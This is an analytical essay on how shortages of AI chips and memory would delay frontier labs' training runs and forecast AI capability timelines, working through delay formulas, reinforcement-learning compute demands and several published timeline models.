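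A delayed model is poor evidence that a lab has taken compute away from training, because delays can have other causes. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model in 2026 over security concerns. Such a delay may free chips for users for a few months.

Anthropic could spend five times as much on research in 2026 and still serve more customers than in 2025. If it lost some of its compute supply, it might have to break promises to existing customers or stop research already under way. No lab has had to make that choice on a large scale.

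### Why a shortage of memory is different

The calculations so far treat compute as a single quantity that a lab can move between uses. But a shortage of memory affects some uses more than others.

A language model generates text one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers set in training, from its memory. One read can serve many conversations at once, but the chip also has to read a separate cache for each conversation, which holds intermediate results for all the text so far. The speed at which a chip can read memory often limits how fast it generates text, and the space left for caches limits how many conversations it can handle at once. In pre-training, the chip processes many tokens of existing text in parallel, so it does more calculation with each read, and the speed of calculation is more often the limit.

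An accelerator with 192 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 8 terabytes a second takes 24 milliseconds to read its full memory. If parameters and caches fill that memory, no conversation can advance by more than about 42 tokens a second, however fast the chip calculates. Nvidia's cut to Rubin's published bandwidth lowered this kind of ceiling by 13%.

Less memory per chip can reduce serving capacity more than proportionally. Suppose a chip holds 288 gigabytes, the model's parameters take up 100 and each conversation needs 1. The chip can handle 188 conversations. If a shortage leads the designer to fit only 192 gigabytes, a third less, the chip can handle 92, about half as many. A lab can reduce this loss by spreading the model over more chips. If each chip holds only 20 gigabytes of parameters, the number of conversations it can handle falls by 36% with the same cut in memory.

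H100-equivalents don't capture this loss because they measure only calculation speed. A lab could receive every H100-equivalent it had planned for and still have to turn users away if each chip had less memory. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* describes an estimate of serving capacity based on HBM supply, in which the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million AI agents at once on frontier models.

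Reinforcement learning has made training less likely to be protected from a memory shortage. If training needed only fast calculation, designers could ship the same number of chips with less memory on each, and labs might use them for pre-training while serving fewer users. But in reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, the model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the results, and the lab adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more common. Most of the work is generating the attempts, which puts the same demands on memory as serving users. Denain and Wu therefore assume that chips reach only 15–35% of their peak speed in pre-training and considerably less in reinforcement learning.

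Suppose a lab plans to split a run's chips equally between pre-training and reinforcement learning, but each chip has less memory than expected and can generate a third less text. The reinforcement learning would then need 50% more chips, and the whole run 25% more. Even if the lab received as many chips as it had planned, it would have to find the additional 25% or accept a smaller run.

Reinforcement learning is easier to fit around other work, because many separate groups of chips can generate attempts at the same time, including machines that serve users during the day. Alderson suspects that labs already use idle night-time capacity this way, though he thinks they would rather sell it. If he is right, a lab short of chips could keep part of its largest run going without building a cluster for that part. But it would have to decide, hour by hour, whether to use each machine to train the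 next model or serve paying customers.

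## How much delay a shortage would cause

Forecasts of AI progress usually give dates, so a forecaster has to convert lost compute into lost time.

### From lost compute to lost time

Suppose a lab's compute grows by a factor *g* each year, and a shock leaves it a fraction *x* below its planned path. The lab then has only as much compute as it had planned to have at some earlier date. The gap between the two dates is

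delay = −ln(1 − *x*) / ln(*g*) years.

If a lab plans to quadruple its compute in a year, new chips make up three quarters of its planned year-end stock. Losing 20% of those chips leaves the stock 15% below plan and the lab about 1.4 months behind. In the base example, where labs outbid other buyers and lose only 8% of their new chips, the stock is 6% below plan and the delay is about half a month. Outbidding other buyers therefore shortens the delay by a little under four weeks.

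The table applies the formula to other cases from earlier examples.

| Case | Loss of new chips | Year-end stock below plan | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab outbids other buyers (base example) | 8% | 6% | 0.5 months |
| Lab has a fixed budget | 18% | 13.5% | 1.3 months |
| Suppliers cut every order equally | 20% | 15% | 1.4 months |
| Lab has no contract, and 70% of output is committed | 38% | 28.5% | 2.9 months |
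| Cloud providers put the lab last | 40% | 30% | 3.1 months |

These are the delays at the end of the year in which the shortage occurs. If the lab then buys as many chips as it had planned, its shortfall shrinks from 15% to less than 4% a year later, and the delay from 1.4 months to ten days. But if the lab can only afford chips in proportion to the compute it already has, for example because its revenue depends on that compute, it stays 1.4 months behind.

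Even a permanent 20% cut in the lab's purchases puts it at most 1.9 months behind, as long as the purchases keep growing as fast as planned.

### When growth itself slows

A lasting fall in the growth rate causes a much longer delay. If a lab's compute triples every year for three years instead of quadrupling, it ends up with 27 times its original compute instead of 64 times. By the formula, it is then about 7.5 months behind schedule. If its compute keeps tripling, the lab needs another 9.4 months to reach the level it had planned for the end of the third year, and it falls further behind every year.

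Labs would also find it harder to escape a lasting slowdown by outbidding others. In the earlier illustration, the two labs' share of world compute rises from 20% to 47% in three years, while world compute triples each year. If world compute instead grew 2.5-fold a year and the labs' growth slowed in proportion, they would end the three years 4.7 months behind their original path. To stay on that path, they would need 82% of the world's compute by the end of the period.

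Progress would continue even if the labs ran out of compute to take from others. Epoch AI points out that constant spending on chips would still enlarge the stock for years, and that chips would keep improving. But the delays could become long. Epoch AI estimated that slower growth, with no sudden loss of chips, would delay a trillion-dollar cluster by five years.

### From compute to what AI systems can do

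A one-month delay in compute may not delay AI capabilities by a month, because better algorithms also improve AI systems. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) works out how the two delays are related. It measures capabilities by time horizon, a metric from the AI evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, such as 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. From 2019 to 2025, the 50% horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months.

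Their argument starts from the assumption that the time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, *A*:

*Y* = *F*(*AC*).

The product *AC* is called effective compute. If better algorithms double *A*, a lab can train an equally capable model with half the computation.

Algorithms improve through experiments, which use an amount of compute *E*:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ.

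Here λ measures how much extra experiments speed up progress, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to *E*^λ / *A*^β. That rate stays constant only if *A*^β grows as fast as *E*^λ, so algorithms end up growing λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that, at compute's recent growth rate, half of any gap from this steady state closes within months.

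Combining these results gives

growth of *Y* = γ × (growth of *C* + (λ/β) × growth of *E*),

where growth means the yearly change in the logarithm. The factor γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises for each 1% of extra training compute, with algorithms held fixed.

If training and experiments keep constant shares of a lab's research compute, *C* and *E* grow at the same rate as the total. Whitfill and colleagues observe that time horizons and OpenAI's research compute had both grown at steady rates until 2025, which implies that γ was constant. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of research compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

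The researchers used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models to test whether γ is constant. Within each family, the developer used nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute, so differences in performance should mostly reflect compute. The researchers gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level and fitted a single value of γ to all 30 data points. The fit explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after they adjusted for models trained on more or less data than was ideal for their size. They estimated γ at about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

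The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is limited. It comes from only two model families, and they inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. The gains also levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and other theories could equally explain a constant γ.

The forecast is based on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030. Under these projections, its compute would keep growing at close to the past rate until about 2028, and then growth would slow. As a result, models would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. They would reach 80% reliability on these tasks seven years later than on the old trend.

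Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require comes after compute growth slows. In the main forecast, AI completes one-week tasks at 50% reliability two years later than it otherwise would. The delay grows to seven years if extra compute brings diminishing gains, and the results for the largest models show some sign of this. Whitfill and colleagues describe the scenario as primarily illustrative.

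The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that experimental compute is the only limit on algorithmic research. This rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AI researchers improve algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. If one began, a compute slowdown would matter much less. Adding human researchers to the model, based on OpenAI's growing staff, changes the result only slightly. Halving compute growth then reduces time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

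Time horizons have grown faster since then. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland put the current doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months respectively, down from their earlier estimate of 5.5. OpenAI's compute grew about as fast in 2025 as in 2024, so faster compute growth does not obviously explain the change.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo had suggested another cause of the speedup in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*. Labs had rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning since 2024, and they could not keep up that pace once it took up most of their training compute. If he is right, the trend should slow again. If it does not, models will reach more milestones before compute growth slows, and those milestones will be delayed less than Whitfill and colleagues predicted.

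### When a lab protects the run and cuts experiments

The same equation shows how much a lab gains by taking compute from other research to protect its largest run. Suppose λ/β is 1, close to the 0.95 that Whitfill and colleagues quote for OpenAI, and the lab plans to quadruple both its training and experimental compute each year.

| Yearly growth of training compute | Yearly growth of experimental compute | Yearly growth of effective compute | Fall in time horizon growth |
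|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 4× | 16× | 0% |
| 4× | 3× | 12× | 10% |
| 3× | 3× | 9× | 21% |

Keeping training compute on its planned path avoids only half of the slowdown. The other half still occurs because algorithms improve more slowly.

In practice, the lab would avoid less than half of the delay, because it has to take compute for the run from its experiments. Suppose the run takes 10% of research compute, and a shortage leaves research compute 15% below plan. To keep the run at full size, the lab has to cut compute for experiments to 17% below plan. Once algorithmic progress has adjusted, the lab is about 0.8 months behind, compared with 1.4 months if it had cut everything equally, and a forecaster who looked only at the size of the run would miss this delay.

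For small losses, the fraction of the delay that remains when a lab protects a run taking a share *r* of its research compute is

(λ/β) / ((1 + λ/β)(1 − *r*)).

With λ/β at 1, if the run takes 10% of research compute, protecting it cuts the delay to 56% of what it would otherwise be. If the run takes 40%, the figure is 83%, and if it takes half, protecting it does not reduce the delay. An even split also gives the lab the most effective compute in this model, so a lab that already divides its research compute this way gains nothing by moving more of it into the run.

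Labs seem to devote far less than half of their compute to final runs, judging by Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI. OpenAI may have found experiments much more valuable than a λ/β of 1 implies. If so, protecting the final run would save OpenAI even less time.

If a lab cuts experiments instead of shrinking the training run, the setback also comes later. A lab trains each model with methods its researchers have already found, so in a brief shortage it could release its next model on time but fall behind on the one after.

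### What the size of the largest run leaves out

Labs also need compute to run AI systems that do research. In his forecast for *AI 2027*, Dean expected the leading company to use 1% of its compute for this in 2024 and 6% in late 2027. He did not expect the share to go higher, because additional AI researchers would have too little compute for their experiments. Over the same period, he expected the share used for experiments to grow from 4% to 35%, and the share used for training runs to shrink from 40% to 20%.

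His starting figures probably understate how much compute goes to experiments, given Denain and Wu's later estimate, although he may have counted some unreleased models as training. If he is right about the trend, the largest run will become a worse guide to the pace of AI research. A lab could protect its largest run during a shortage and still have fewer AI researchers working and less compute for their experiments.

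Frontier labs can learn from methods that other developers publish, so when the labs outbid those developers for chips, they also reduce the supply of new ideas they could use. In the base example, other buyers lose 28% of their new chips. If those buyers had planned to triple their compute, they end the year 19% below plan.

Suppose a frontier lab gets 30% of its algorithmic progress from outside experiments and the rest from its own. The total contribution from experiments then falls by as much as it would if experimental compute were 10% below plan, although the lab's own compute is only 6% below. With λ/β at 1, the delay rises from 16 days to about 23. The 30% is invented, and the true share is hard to estimate because frontier labs publish little about where their methods come from.

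The right measure of compute therefore depends on the forecast. The size of the largest run is most useful for predicting how much computation goes into the next flagship model. A lab's total research compute is better for predicting how fast that lab will improve its models. World compute matters more for how quickly the whole field advances and how widely people can use AI, and buyers cannot protect that total by outbidding each other.

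A shortage can also reduce the money available for later chips. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, includes this effect. In the model, investment pays for effective compute, which lets AI automate more work. Automation raises economic output, and part of that output pays for further investment, so a loss of chips in one year lowers investment in the next.

Suppose a shortage cuts one lab's revenue by 10%, and because of this the lab buys 5% fewer chips than planned the following year. If it had planned to quadruple its compute that year, it ends up with almost 4% less compute than planned, which adds about ten days to the delay.

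*GATE* probably exaggerates how quickly investment responds. Epoch AI doubts the model's result that $25 trillion should be invested in AI immediately, and notes that the model does not explicitly include many of the delays in building factories and data centres.

### How timeline models use compute

Dean calculated the compute used by each training run in *AI 2027* by multiplying world compute by the leading company's share, the fraction of its compute used for training, and the length of the run. For the fictional model Agent-2, which trains from April 2026 to March 2027, he assumed that the world has 38 million H100-equivalents, the company has 14% of them, and it uses 36% of its share for training. The run therefore uses about 1.9 million H100-equivalents.

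To add a chip shortage to this forecast, a modeller would have to change both world compute and the company's share of it. At Dean's growth rates, a year with 20% fewer new chips would leave world compute 11% below his forecast. With a pass-through of 0.4, the company's compute would be about 6% below forecast, so its share would rise from 14% to 14.9%. If the modeller left the share at 14%, the modelled run would shrink by about twice as much as it should.

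The AI Futures Project has since replaced the *AI 2027* timelines model with one that treats compute in more detail. The model's first major milestone is the automated coder, an AI system so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. As in Whitfill and colleagues' work, capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by software efficiency. But software progress depends on research labour as well as experimental compute, and AI systems can supply some of that labour. Progress can therefore speed up without more chips, though a shortage of experimental compute limits how much.

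When the forecasters introduced this model in December 2025, they expected the leading project's compute and staff to grow more slowly, which made the median date for full coding automation about a year later. Including experimental compute added roughly another year.

In a later update, the AI Futures Project began to simulate the leading developer's training run explicitly, because a lab has to train a model before it can benefit from many software improvements. With this change, users can also test policies that reduce the compute available for AI development, and could test a chip shortage the same way.

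The model takes the leading project's compute as an input, so a modeller has to adjust the shortage for pass-through before entering it as a loss. In the base example, a project that had planned fourfold growth would lose 6% of its total compute. Entering 20% instead would overstate the initial delay by a factor of more than three. If the lab protects its training run, the modeller should also enter a smaller loss for training than for experiments.

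The baseline compute projection may be a larger source of error than the shock. The AI Futures Project has not updated its compute projections since December 2025, and Brendan Halstead, another of its forecasters, now expects more spending on AI infrastructure than he did then. If the leading lab has 18% more compute than the model assumes, losing 15% of that compute would only return the lab to roughly the level the model projected.

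METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes the role of compute easier to see. Thomas Kwa, who built the model, needed 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Software efficiency *S* improves according to

d*S*/d*t* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β),

where *L* is human labour, *f* is the fraction of research tasks that AI has automated, and *C* is compute. As effective compute, *C* × *S*, grows, so does the automated fraction, though it never quite reaches 100%. Humans concentrate on the tasks that remain, which is why the equation divides their labour by 1 − *f*.

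Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards, while software efficiency initially grows fivefold a year, so effective compute initially grows 13-fold a year. If compute is 15% below its assumed path for a year, the direct loss sets effective compute back by about 0.8 months. With values from the middle of Kwa's ranges, research also produces about 11% less, which adds roughly another 0.8 months of delay.

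The total of about 1.6 months is close to the 1.4 months from the simple formula. If bidding limits the lab's loss to 6%, the delay is about 0.6 months. These estimates leave out later effects, such as slower research because fewer tasks are automated, but the simple formula seems adequate for a shock of this size.

### When something else is holding up the run

A late delivery of chips delays a training run only if the lab would otherwise have been ready to start. Suppose a lab expects its chips in June, power for its data centre in August and approval from its safety team in September. If the chips arrive six weeks late, the run still starts in September. Adding up the separate delays would overstate the total, because the run can start as soon as the last requirement is met.

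Safety problems can delay a run for an unknown length of time. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. During such a pause, extra chips cannot advance the run, although the lab may have other uses for them. If a shortage began during the pause and the lab received its missing chips before training resumed, the shortage would not delay the run.

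Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists tighter regulation, a change in investor sentiment and shortages of chips or energy among the developments that could take AI off its current growth path. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that natural text data will run out in about 2029, around the time that funding can no longer sustain the current pace of growth unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. A lab that has run out of useful training data gains less from a larger run, so it loses less if it cannot get the chips for one.

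A lack of money, by contrast, makes the effect of a chip shortage worse.

Some delays add up. If chips arrive six weeks late and the lab then has to train six weeks longer because it received too few, the model is finished 12 weeks late. Losses of compute and algorithmic efficiency also combine. If training compute is 6% below plan and algorithms are 5% less efficient than planned, effective compute is about 11% below plan.

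A forecaster who does not know what will limit the next run can multiply the expected delay by the probability that the shortage will be the limit. If there is a 40% chance that something else will delay the run longer than the shortage would, the expected delay falls from 1.4 months to about 0.8 without protection, and from 0.5 months to 0.3 with it.

The right size of this adjustment depends on what the forecast assumes. The AI Futures Project now assumes in its dates that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it down. A chip shortage cannot overlap with a regulatory pause in such a forecast, so more of the delay from the shortage should count.

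### How the delays compare with disagreements about timelines

Forecasters disagree about AI timelines by far more than the four weeks or so that a lab saves by outbidding others during a one-year, 20% shortage. In April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030, so four weeks is about 4% of the gap between them. In a single quarter, both forecasters had moved their medians earlier by about a year and a half, partly because new models did better than they had expected.

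Each forecaster's own uncertainty is even larger. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 10% chance that coding automation would arrive by mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085. One uncertain parameter of the AI Futures Model controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, and METR notes that changing it can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

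Only a lasting slowdown in compute growth produces delays on the scale of the four to seven years that Whitfill and colleagues projected for one-month tasks. In a one-year shortage, the difference between a lab losing 8% and 20% of its new chips should barely change a long-range forecast. It could matter more for a forecast of which lab will release the best model that year, since a rival with better access to chips could gain several weeks.
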